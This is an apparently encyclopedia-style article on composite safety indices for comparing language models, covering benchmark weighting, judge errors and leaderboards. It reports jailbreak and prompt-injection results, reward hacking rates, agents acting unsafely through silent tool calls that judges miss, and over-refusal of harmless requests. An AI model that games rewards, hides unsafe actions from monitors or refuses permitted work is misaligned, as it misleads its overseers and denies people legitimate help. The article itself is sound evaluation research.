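# Composite safety indices for comparing large language models: weights, identical tests, repeated runs and unseen test sets

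## What a composite safety index is

A composite safety index is a single number that sums up how safely a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, behaves across several tests. Evaluators score the model separately on each kind of behaviour, or dimension, such as whether it refuses to help with a crime or whether it leaks personal data. They then multiply each score by a weight that reflects how much that dimension should count, and add up the results. Because every model gets one number, the evaluators can rank the models.

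### Who wants one number

A company that builds a product on a language model may not have the means to test every model available. Liu (2025), in *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*, announced a safety ranking for customers of Microsoft's model catalogue, with regulated fields such as healthcare, education and financial services in mind. Liu describes how customers can use an accompanying chart of safety against quality to choose either the safest model at a given level of quality or the highest-quality model that meets a minimum level of safety. The safety figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts to elicit unsafe behaviour that succeed, so a lower number is better.

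Choosing the safer model is rarely a one-time decision. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) describes a team that has to decide which candidate model is safer for its own language and sector, then rerun the tests when the models are updated. The example is a Norwegian public agency that wants a locally run model for public-service guidance. Developers face the same task with their own releases, since a new version can be better at one thing and worse at another. Regulators have a further reason to want a common figure, because developers decide which test results to publish. A number that an outsider computes in the same way for every company does not depend on that decision.

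One reason to combine several benchmarks, which are published sets of test prompts with scoring rules, is that the same models can rank differently on each. Microsoft's main safety ranking used only one, HarmBench, and Liu concedes that no single open-source benchmark can represent all of model safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compares three benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser, and finds that they put the same 18 models in different orders. The benchmarks target different behaviours, so the paper does not treat the disagreement as a defect in any of them, but it does make one a poor substitute for another for ranking models.

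That finding supports combining several tests, but it is also an argument against doing so. If the tests measure different things, it is not obvious what their sum measures, and the order of the models will depend on which tests the evaluators include and how heavily they weight each one. A table with a separate score for each dimension would avoid this problem, but buyers would have to combine the scores themselves.

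### HELM Safety

An early attempt to run one set of safety tests on many models came from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models in November 2024. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, in *HELM Safety*, ran five existing benchmarks on 24 prominent models and published the results as a leaderboard. (HELM stands for Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, the centre's wider testing project.)

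They were responding to patchy safety reporting. The best-known leaderboards already gave fairly standard results for general ability, but each developer tended to report its own small selection of safety tests. A survey they cite found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which were in use on state-of-the-art models as of March 2024. Outside testing had not filled the gap. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, had released results for five models without naming them, and the wider research community could not corroborate the pre-release tests that independent groups such as METR and Apollo Research ran for Anthropic and OpenAI.

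The five benchmarks differ a lot in size and kind. BBQ has 58,492 questions about social bias. Each follows a short story about members of two social groups, and the model must pick one of them or answer that it does not know. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 short, plainly unsafe requests. HarmBench contributes 321 harmful prompts, and AnthropicRedTeam contributes 38,961 attempts to draw out harmful answers.

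XSTest, which has 450 prompts, is the only one of these tests that a model can fail by being too cautious. It mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Docker process (stop a program on a computer). An index needs some test for over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. Without one, as Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) points out, a model that refused everything would come first.

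Kaiyom and colleagues put each of the five benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher meaning safer, and took the unweighted mean. The June 20, 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first; Anthropic released another version under the same name that October. They also said that the leaderboard could not be used to designate any model as safe, and that even the best performers were very likely to show unsafe behaviour somewhere. The HELM Safety leaderboard later grew, and AIMS's *XSTest*, an entry in a Stanford laboratory's catalogue of benchmarks, draws on its results for 81 models.

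### From one prompt to a rank

An item is one test prompt or task. For example, one of the 100 items in SimpleSafetyTests asks for an email that persuades strangers to give the sender their money. The task suite is the full set of items given to a model. A harness is software that sends the items to the model and records the answers, and a run is one pass through the whole suite.

Llama 3 70B-Chat and GPT-4 Turbo both wrote the email after acknowledging that the request might be unethical. They refused every other request in SimpleSafetyTests.

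Next, a person, a fixed rule or another language model has to judge whether the answer was safe. A fixed rule was enough for BBQ because its questions are multiple choice. For the other four benchmarks, the HELM team used two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, and averaged their scores. They had considered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it often refused to grade harmful text, and on the worst batch it returned a usable verdict for only 73% of the answers.

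Suppose that both judges give the email the lowest possible mark and the 99 refusals the highest. The model's score on this benchmark is then 99/100, or 0.99. With *n* scores *s* and weights *w* that sum to 1, the index is

*I* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

and a plain mean of five benchmarks is the case in which every weight is 1/5. The email therefore costs the model 0.01 × 1/5 = 0.002 on the index.

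Whether 0.002 changes a model's rank depends on how close the next model is. *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, reports HELM Safety results retrieved in November 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick both have an average of 0.91. Recomputing the averages from the five rounded scores gives about 0.914 and 0.906, a gap of 0.008 that four answers like the email would close.

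The same figures show that an average can hide a low score. xAI's Grok-4 averages 0.84 despite scoring 0.40 on HarmBench, because its other four scores are between 0.92 and 0.97. Across the six models with results, HarmBench scores range from 0.40 to 0.98, while the best and worst models differ by at most 0.08 on each of the other four benchmarks. HarmBench therefore mostly determines how the models rank, even though it has a fifth of the weight.

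All of these numbers also depend on the set-up, which is everything around the model during a test: the access point, standing instructions, tools, filters, time limits and judge. HELM sends HarmBench's harmful requests to the model directly. According to AIMS's *HarmBench*, the original benchmark applies 16 attack methods to them and uses a different judge. Kaiyom and colleagues tried one such attack on nine models, adding text to each request that is meaningless to human readers but can get past a model's safeguards. Claude 3 Haiku's score fell from 0.913 to 0.625 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.849 to 0.765, which reversed their order although the underlying requests were the same.

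### Three made-up models

The table below gives invented scores for three models on four dimensions, because real leaderboards are too complex for a worked example. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer. Prompt injection is an attack that tries to redirect a model by hiding instructions in content it processes, such as a web page it has to summarise. The last column is the plain average, which gives each dimension a weight of 1/4.

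| Model | Prompt-injection resistance | Data protection | Refusal of harmful requests | Answering harmless requests | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 90 | 92 | 50 | 81.75 |
| B | 80 | 82 | 80 | 82 | 81.0 |
| C | 98 | 60 | 85 | 78 | 80.25 |

Model A ranks first but refuses half of the harmless requests. Model B is moderately good at everything. Model C has the best score in the table, for resisting prompt injection, but is weak at protecting data. Such uneven profiles are plausible, since *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports scores that differed significantly between safety domains as well as between models.

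The averages lie within 1.5 points of each other, while the scores for answering harmless requests differ by as much as 32 points. A model would rank first under any set of positive weights if it scored at least as high as the others on every dimension and higher than each of them on at least one. No model here meets that condition. A beats B on three dimensions but scores far lower on the fourth, and in each of the other two pairs, each model leads on two dimensions. The order therefore depends partly on the scores and partly on the rule for combining them, and other defensible rules put B or C first.

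Readers comparing published indices should also check whether a higher score means a safer or a riskier model. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, publishes a Risk Index that averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* explains that lower scores are safer.

### Indices of company conduct

Some well-known safety rankings compare companies rather than models. The main example is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose Summer 2026 edition compares nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future systems), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Many of the indicators cover company practices rather than a model's answers, such as whether a company protects whistleblowers or lets outsiders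 test a model before release.

The method also differs. Staff collect public documents and survey replies, and seven experts use this evidence to give each company a letter grade in each domain, though not every expert grades every domain. The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so the experts decide for themselves which matter most. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averages the experts' grades within each domain, and then averages the domains. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral came last with 0.33.

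HELM Safety, an index of model behaviour, is one of the nine indicators in the current-harms domain, so it contributes only a little to this index of conduct. If an expert weighted the nine equally, HELM Safety would make up 1/9 of that domain and 1/54 of the overall grade, or just under 2%. A company can therefore get good test results and a poor grade. The institute credits Alibaba Cloud with stronger benchmark performance than expected, but the company still got a D- overall, with Fs for risk assessment and existential safety.

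The grades also depend on how much each company discloses, which need not be the case when evaluators run the tests themselves. The institute admits that it has trouble telling a company with poor practices from one that merely publishes little, and four of the nine companies did not answer its survey. Even companies near the top of the table report little. The grading sheet marks all nine "Not Mentioned" for independent review of their own dangerous-capability evaluations.

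A conduct index gives a buyer one grade per company, even if that company's models differ in safety. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) makes a similar point, that the scores do not certify how safely an individual model performs in production. To judge that, a buyer needs an index of model behaviour, and HELM Safety no longer covers new models. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, the project went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, and its volunteer maintainers will add no new evaluations to the leaderboards.

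## Which safety dimensions current indices measure

Kaiyom and colleagues sorted the harms in HELM Safety into six categories: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. All six concern what a model writes in reply to a user. Companies now let models read outside documents, look up customer records and operate software, and each of these uses can cause harm in new ways. Each of the main indices published since mid-2025 covers a different subset of these new harms.

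### What can go wrong once a model is in use

The most familiar dimension is whether a model refuses plainly harmful requests, such as requests for help building a bomb. Its counterpart is whether the model answers harmless ones.

A user who gets a refusal may try a jailbreak, which is any technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Prompt injection needs a separate test because the attacker is a third party, and the user may be honest. In a contest in March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attacks on agents running on 22 models. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that attacks hidden in outside material worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks, so an index that tests only direct attacks would miss the more successful kind.

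A model also has to protect the private material it works with, such as customer records, company files or a company's confidential instructions to the model. Factual accuracy matters for safety whenever someone acts on an answer, for example by following wrong advice about a medicine. Ubicloud, a cloud-hosting company, scores accuracy more narrowly, by whether a model stays faithful to the source material it is given. Bias usually means treating people differently because of the group they belong to.

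Safe tool use concerns what an agent does with its access to email, code or payments. An agent can cause harm even when no one is attacking it. In reward hacking, for example, the agent exploits a loophole to score well on a task without doing the task.

These dimensions overlap. If a hidden instruction in an email makes an agent send a customer's address to a stranger, the agent has failed at prompt-injection resistance, data protection and safe tool use. An index that tests all three may count one weakness three times, but testing only one may miss other routes to the same leak.

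### Two lists of risks

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, drew up its list with the help of tests by more than 30 companies and comments from more than 60. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines, names five risks:

- hallucination and inaccuracy, meaning false statements about the world or about a specific source, such as a company's policies
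- bias in decision making
- undesirable content, which is socially harmful, illegal or against policy
- data leakage
- vulnerability to adversarial prompts, including jailbreaks and prompt injection

Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA wrote the other list, a taxonomy of risks for businesses. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published it alongside its safety index in December 2026. The taxonomy also has five areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias.

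Three of the taxonomy's headings nearly match IMDA's, but the lists differ in two important ways. None of the taxonomy's example risks concerns factual accuracy, which comes first on IMDA's list. IMDA has no heading for human-AI interaction, under which the taxonomy gives the examples of deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and dark patterns (tricks that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make).

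Similar headings can also cover different risks. IMDA's adversarial prompts are attacks on the application, while the taxonomy's cybersecurity area includes "offensive cyber", where the model helps someone attack a third party. A model could resist manipulation well and still write malicious code on request.

IMDA's list is for developers who test a finished application, such as a customer-service chatbot, whose answers they can check against the company's own documents. NVIDIA and Microsoft's list is for businesses that deploy open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. IMDA also says each organisation has to set its own pass mark, because a medical diagnosis tool has to be more accurate than a general enquiry service.

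IMDA recommends public benchmarks for some risks, such as MLCommons' AILuminate for undesirable content in a Western context, but it recommends none for bias or data leakage. What counts as fair depends on the decision being made, and what counts as a leak depends on which data the application can reach. An index that ranks models on a common scale can therefore either test for these two risks in a general way that may not fit a buyer's case, or leave them out.

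### Refusing dangerous requests

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on December 1, 2026, covers 56 models and combines five evaluations: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA, OR-Bench-AA and AA-Safety-Adversarial. Artificial Analysis developed only the last, which checks whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. The other four are public tests. FORTRESS comes from the data company Scale AI and concerns national security and public safety. It tests for both over-refusal and jailbreaks, which Scale Labs, the company's research arm, says are often tested separately.

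Artificial Analysis computes two rates for each model. The refusal rate *R* is the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the compliance rate *C* is the percentage of harmless requests that it answers. The harmless requests concern the same types of harm as the harmful ones, so a model cannot do well by refusing everything that mentions a dangerous subject. The index is a "refusal-weighted mean" of the two. For an ordinary weighted average this would be

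*I* = *wR* + (1 − *w*)*C*, with *w* greater than 1/2.

Under this formula, a model that refused everything would score 100*w*, or 60 if *w* is 0.6 and 80 if *w* is 0.8. Raising the weight on refusals therefore reduces the penalty for excessive caution. Artificial Analysis justifies the extra weight by citing the severity of the harms it tests for.

Almost everyone condemns those harms, and they have no legitimate use. Artificial Analysis says its industry partners identified them as the most concerning. It deliberately omits bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the correct response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy because so much depends on context. This selection makes the scores easier to defend, since few people will dispute that the model should have refused, but it also makes the index much narrower than the taxonomy. Eleven of the taxonomy's 15 example risks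 are marked as future scope, which leaves offensive cyber, self-harm, child safety and CBRNE (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons).

The index also omits harmful tool use. Artificial Analysis introduces the index by mentioning recent incidents in which models persistently pursued a goal and caused harmful side effects, but it lists "malicious tool calls" as future scope. A high score is therefore evidence that a model refuses dangerous requests, but much weaker evidence about how it would act as an agent.

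FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, also measures refusals of dangerous requests, but its headline figure is an estimate of how much money an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak" for a model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports this estimate for four models. A jailbreak counts as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The five domains are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

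The researchers ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), defines the headline figure as the average cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search. The results below are from *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

| Model | Cost of finding one universal jailbreak | Found by random search (1,000 attacks) | Found with expert guidance (500 attacks) |
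|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | about $58 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about $278 | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | more than $14,200 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | more than $14,200 | 0 | 0 |

The last two costs are lower bounds because no attack succeeded, so there was no average to compute. In general, 1,000 independent failed attacks rule out a success rate above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but they cannot show that the rate is zero. The figures therefore do not distinguish Claude Fable 5 from GPT-5.6 Sol, and the "hundredfold gap" in FAR.AI's announcement is a minimum.

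Random search represents a low-effort attacker. With expert guidance, 77% of the attacks on Grok 4.5 and 46% of those on Gemini 3.1 Pro were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% for random search. The order of the two models is the same under both methods, but the gap between them is proportionally smaller with expert guidance. FAR.AI cautions that it tested only a representative set of attacks, and that the amounts reflect the use of its own tools rather than a market price.

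A price is easier to understand than a score of 85 out of 100, but it includes nothing like the compliance rate, so a model that refused every request would look as secure as the best models in the table.

### Agents that cheat or follow hidden instructions

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on the same day as the Artificial Analysis index. The tracker covers much of what that index omits. According to iAfrica, the tracker's 17 benchmarks include tests of reward hacking, prompt injection, dark patterns, ideological bias and excessive token use (generating far more text than a task needs).

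Reward hacking rates varied widely among the models tested on 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Google's models did much better on prompt injection. Testers compromised Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time. Anthropic's models did nearly as well. NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst result, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

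A model counts as compromised within 15 attacks if any of the 15 succeeds, so this rate will usually be higher than the success rate of a single attack. If each attack had an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 15 worked would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. Gray Swan's 2.3% is therefore not directly comparable with a rate per attempt from another source.

Both news reports give results test by test, with no overall score. Readers can see the trade-offs, but a buyer who wants a ranking has to decide how much weight to give a point of reward hacking relative to a point of prompt injection.

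### Political values and public records

Other indices measure things that Artificial Analysis and FAR.AI would not count as refusals. EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026) ranks 17 models on four criteria: adherence to human rights principles, endorsement of democracy, historical accuracy and avoidance of socially harmful actions. EuroSafeAI derives these criteria from the EU AI Act, the case law of the European Court of Human Rights and its own test protocols. It weights them equally and converts the result to a letter grade, with an A for 80 or more.

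Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first in EuroSafeAI's ranking of 17 models with a score of 81 and was the only one to get an A. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79 and GPT-5.5 scored 76, while a multi-agent version of Grok 4.20 came last with 60. EuroSafeAI labels the data preliminary. It names four dimensions but lists only three scores per model, and each model's overall score is the mean of those three. One of the named dimensions therefore either has no effect on the ranking or shares a score with another.

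RiskRubric, from the industry nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance, is broader still. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) lists the six "pillars" on which RiskRubric grades more than 40 models from A to F. Three of them resemble dimensions in other indices: security (prompt injection, jailbreaks and hostile code), privacy, and safety (filters for harmful content). Reliability, another pillar, means that a model gives consistent output when testers repeat a prompt, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer would count as reliable.

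The remaining pillars are transparency, which covers published data sources, training disclosures and licence terms, and reputation, which tracks a model's history and improvement over time. Neither tests how the model behaves now, so two models that gave identical answers could get different grades because one developer published more documents. A security team may well want to know about both, but including them makes RiskRubric partly a measure of developers' conduct. Sima does not give a formula for combining the six grades into one.

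The table below sets the five measures side by side.

| Measure | Dimensions | Tests | Models | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Refusing harmful requests, with and without adversarial techniques; answering harmless ones | 5 evaluations | 56 | Refusal-weighted mean |
| Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker | Reward hacking, prompt injection, dark patterns, token use, ideological bias and others | 17 benchmarks | Models from at least 7 developers | Separate rate for each test in launch reports |
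| FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* | Jailbreak resistance in 5 domains | 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks per model | 4 | Average cost in dollars of finding a universal jailbreak |
| EuroSafeAI Alignment Index | Human rights, democracy, historical accuracy, socially harmful actions | Its own protocols; 3 scores per model | 17 | Equal-weight mean and letter grade |
| RiskRubric | Transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety, reputation | Over 1,000 reliability prompts, over 200 adversarial prompts, document reviews | More than 40 | Letter grade, A to F |

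### Ties between testers and developers

Some of the organisations that choose the tests also have an interest in the results. NVIDIA makes the Nemotron models and co-wrote the taxonomy that Artificial Analysis uses. The index has 24 partners besides NVIDIA and Microsoft, including model developers such as AI21 and NAVER. The partners identified the harms of most concern, so companies with their own models had a say in what counts as safety. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026), NVIDIA is also expected to buy another partner, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, for $12.93 billion.

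Scale AI, which makes FORTRESS, one of the five evaluations, has a more direct interest in how well a particular developer does. Its *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes giving Nemotron models extra training in four of the taxonomy's risk areas. This interest need not distort the index, because one reason to publish safety scores is to get developers to improve their models.

Gray Swan sells security products to the companies whose models it tests. Its *Latest News* announces a $40 million funding round and names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform. Gray Swan developed 12 new benchmarks with NVIDIA and is also a partner of the Artificial Analysis index, so the two measures are less independent than they might seem. According to iAfrica, the company says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

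The published results offer some support for that statement, since NVIDIA's model did worst on prompt injection. It would be harder to rule out that developers already using Gray Swan's attacks to strengthen their models are better prepared for Gray Swan's benchmarks. Their models would be more secure against those attacks, but the scores could overstate their resistance to others.

### How the choice of dimensions affects the ranking

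The ranking of the three made-up models depends on which dimensions an index includes. Averaged over all four, Model A came first with 81.75. An index that covered only refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, as Artificial Analysis does, would put C first at equal weights, with 81.5 to B's 81 and A's 71. C would stay ahead of A until refusing harmful requests made up more than 80% of the score. An index that covered only prompt injection and data protection would put C last, with 79 to A's 92.5 and B's 81.

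In the EuroSafeAI ranking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 have identical results on two of the three scores, 100 and 68. The whole gap between them comes from the third score, where Claude has 74 and GPT-5.5 has 59. If EuroSafeAI dropped that score, the two would tie at 84, and Gemini 3.1 Pro would rise from eighth place to third with 83.5.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also shows how much a buyer's impression of a model can depend on which index they see. EuroSafeAI gives it 73 and a B ("good"), and it has the best result of all 17 models on one of the three scores. FAR.AI found 249 universal jailbreaks for the same model. These results don't contradict each other, because respect for democracy and resistance to weapons-related jailbreaks are different things.

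Results for Grok 4.7 show a similar contrast. F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company, ranks Grok 4.7 High third for security in its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, with 93.31 out of 100. In Gray Swan's tests, Grok 4.7 engaged in reward hacking about half the time. F5's "High" label may mean that the two testers used different settings, which could explain part of the contrast.

Such differences can occur even within a single dimension. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 18.10% of the time when made in a single message and 73.35% of the time when spread over a longer conversation. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 2.74% and 24.68%. Attacks on Amazon's Nova Lite succeeded less often in longer conversations, by almost 35 percentage points. The two rates differed by more than 15 points for eight of the 15 models. An index that measures "jailbreak resistance"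 with single messages would therefore be a poor guide to how well a chatbot resists attacks in long conversations.

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) concludes that the safety of leading models varies with language, medium and evaluation method. A good result on English text may not carry over to images or to other languages.

A developer that does well on many dimensions will do well in most indices. Anthropic's models, for example, are at or near the top in EuroSafeAI's ranking, FAR.AI's search for jailbreaks, F5's security scores and both of the Gray Swan tests described above, though these are different versions of Claude and no single model has all of these results. The choice of dimensions matters most for models with uneven scores across dimensions, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

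### Safety scores and general ability

A high safety score can also reflect a model's general capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues combined each model's results on tests of general ability into one capability score, then checked how closely safety benchmark results followed it across dozens of models. Many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. A developer could therefore raise a model's safety score just by making it more capable and present the increase as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

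An index that adds several such benchmarks together may end up ranking models largely by ability. This risk is probably greater for some dimensions than for others. Factual accuracy is a likely case, because more capable models tend to know more. Resistance to attack seems less tied to ability. The Decoder reports that the 2025 contest found little connection between an agent's security and its model's size, raw capability or reasoning time. The three agent benchmarks in *Safety, or Just Capability?* also disagree with each other, so they cannot all track general ability closely.

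The August 6 edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) gives more mixed evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 97.40 for security and averages 23.7% on general tasks, while Claude Opus 5 scores 94.68 and averages 56.3%. GPT-5.4 Nano scores 91.68 for security with an average of only 17.6%. A model therefore does not need to be among the most capable to score well on security. But Claude Fable 5 leads on both measures, and GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.4 Mini are below the Anthropic, NVIDIA and Qwen models on both. F5's monthly ranking also lists only the top ten models, so capable models with poor security would not appear in it.

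Index makers can help readers check whether a safety score partly reflects general ability by publishing ability and safety scores together. Artificial Analysis plots both its Safety Index and the refusal rate against its measure of general intelligence. The separate refusal chart is useful because a more capable model might score higher on the index only because it recognises harmless requests better, without refusing more harmful ones.

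## Turning model answers into dimension scores

To give a model a dimension score from 0 to 100, evaluators have to judge each answer, decide which attempts count and choose a scale. Each decision can change the models' ranking even if every answer stays the same.

### Who judges the answers

The simplest way to score an answer is with a fixed rule. *OPENAGENTSAFETY* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested agents running on seven models in 356 tasks with real tools, such as a web browser, a file system and a messaging platform. Each task has its own script, which inspects the results for harm, such as a deleted protected file or a post containing confidential data. The script applies the same test to every model, but it detects only harm that happened, so it cannot distinguish a careful agent from one that tried to do harm and failed.

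The team therefore also had GPT-4.1 read a record of each agent's reasoning and actions. In the table below, the two "unsafe" columns exclude tasks in which the agent never reached the risky part. The last column counts those tasks as safe, so it equals the GPT-4.1 rate multiplied by the share of tasks in which the agent did reach it.

| Model | Unsafe, judged by GPT-4.1 | Unsafe, judged by scripts | Never reached the risky part | Unsafe share of all tasks (GPT-4.1) |
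|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.1% | 49.1% | 39.7% | 29.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 51.2% | 32.9% | 40.3% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 52.2% | 34.8% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.2% | 32.4% | 46.3% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.8% | 32.8% | 48.9% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 32.6% | 45.0% | 36.2% |
| o3-mini | 72.7% | 32.3% | 43.3% | 41.2% |

GPT-4.1 ranks o3-mini last and the scripts rank it first, but only narrowly, since five of the models are within 0.6 points of each other on the scripts. The rankings differ more clearly for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, which are among the three safest models according to GPT-4.1 but by far the two worst according to the scripts. A likely explanation is that these agents finish more of what they start, so their unsafe actions leave traces that a script can find. They also completed the most tasks correctly.

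GPT-4.1 also missed concrete harm that the scripts found in 6% to 15% of tasks, depending on the model tested, often in tasks involving passwords and other credentials. To measure the error directly, two experts labelled 100 of GPT-4o's attempts by hand and agreed with each other 94% of the time. They found unsafe behaviour in 71.7% of the attempts, while GPT-4.1 found it in 35.9%. A smaller model that other researchers had trained specifically as a safety judge found it in 81.5%, which is closer to the experts' figure, but its labels still differed from theirs on about a quarter of the attempts.

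The effect of such errors on a ranking depends on whether they fall evenly. Suppose a judge misses a share *a* of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share *b* of the safe ones. A model with a true unsafe rate *p* then has a measured rate of

*q* = (1 − *a*)*p* + *b*(1 − *p*).

If the judge's false-alarm rate and miss rate are the same for every model and add up to less than 1, the gaps between models shrink but their order stays the same. The order may change if the judge is more lenient with some models than with others. For example, suppose two models have true unsafe rates of 10% and 12%, and the judge raises no false alarms but misses 10% of the first model's unsafe answers and 40% of the second's. The measured rates are then 9% and 7.2%, so the less safe model appears safer.

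A judge is likely to make more errors on some models than on others. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 often missed unsafe behaviour when an agent carried out a bad request through tool calls without ever saying that it would comply. A model that acts without comment would get a better score than an equally unsafe one that announces its plans. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, also raise the possibility that a judge favours models from its own developer.

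A panel of judges reduces the influence of any one of them, which is why HELM Safety averaged two. Scale AI's *Fortress* also gives its judges a separate marking guide for each item, so that they look for the specific information that would make an answer dangerous. But a panel only helps if its members make different mistakes, because averaging their scores can't correct an error they all make, such as overlooking silent tool calls.

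Whether a model labels something safe or unsafe also depends on its threshold for danger. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) showed models photographs with a user's question, such as which camera settings to use for moving trains. Qwen3.5-2B put the probability of danger at 8.5% when the photographer stood above a rail yard and 26.9% when the photographer stood on the track. It correctly rated the track as more dangerous but labelled both scenes safe, because both probabilities were below 50%. LFM2.5-VL-3B gave 1.8% and 70.4%, so it labelled both correctly. But when asked the camera question without any safety instruction, neither model mentioned the track. A score computed from the labels would therefore favour LFM2.5-VL-3B, even though the two models' answers were equally unhelpful to this user.

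### Which attempts count

Some attempts produce no verdict. On one set of 1,200 cases, Barrios and Barrios report 81.8% accuracy for Muse Spark 1.3 and 79.2% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They counted unusable responses as wrong, and DeepSeek had 41 of these while Muse Spark had two. Without them, the gap disappears and both models score about 82%. Whether an unusable response should count against a model depends on what the score is for.

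The problem is much larger with agents. In OpenAgentSafety, 35% to 49% of tasks ended before the agent had a chance to do anything unsafe, such as leak a confidential file. Usually the agent had got lost on a website, failed to log in or misused a tool.

Counting these early failures as safe rewards incompetence. It would make DeepSeek-R1 appear safer than GPT-5, with unsafe behaviour in 32.1% of tasks compared with 34.3% (last column of the table). But in tasks where the model reached the risky part, DeepSeek-R1 behaved unsafely 62.8% of the time and GPT-5 52.6%. DeepSeek-R1 appears safer because it fails early more often than any other model. If its developer improved its web browsing and changed nothing else, its safety score would fall.

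*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) provides a more extreme case. It tested six models in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and three other office services. On OpenClaw, a program for running agents, it tried each model with and without scaffolding, which here means documentation for the services plus general instructions on how to behave. Without scaffolding, the models took harmful actions in only 0% to 4% of their attempts at safety tasks, but this was only because they could barely act. They succeeded in 0% to 8% of attempts at ordinary tasks, and between 39% and 65% of attempts ended within three steps. With scaffolding, success on ordinary tasks rose to between 39% and 63%, and the unsafe-action rate rose to between 7% and 23%.

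GPT-5.4 had the lowest unsafe-action rate with scaffolding, at 7%, partly because it refused some tasks. It declined a task 39 times after the simulated software displayed a notice that authentication was disabled. It ignored the same notice when it ran on Codex, OpenAI's own agent program.

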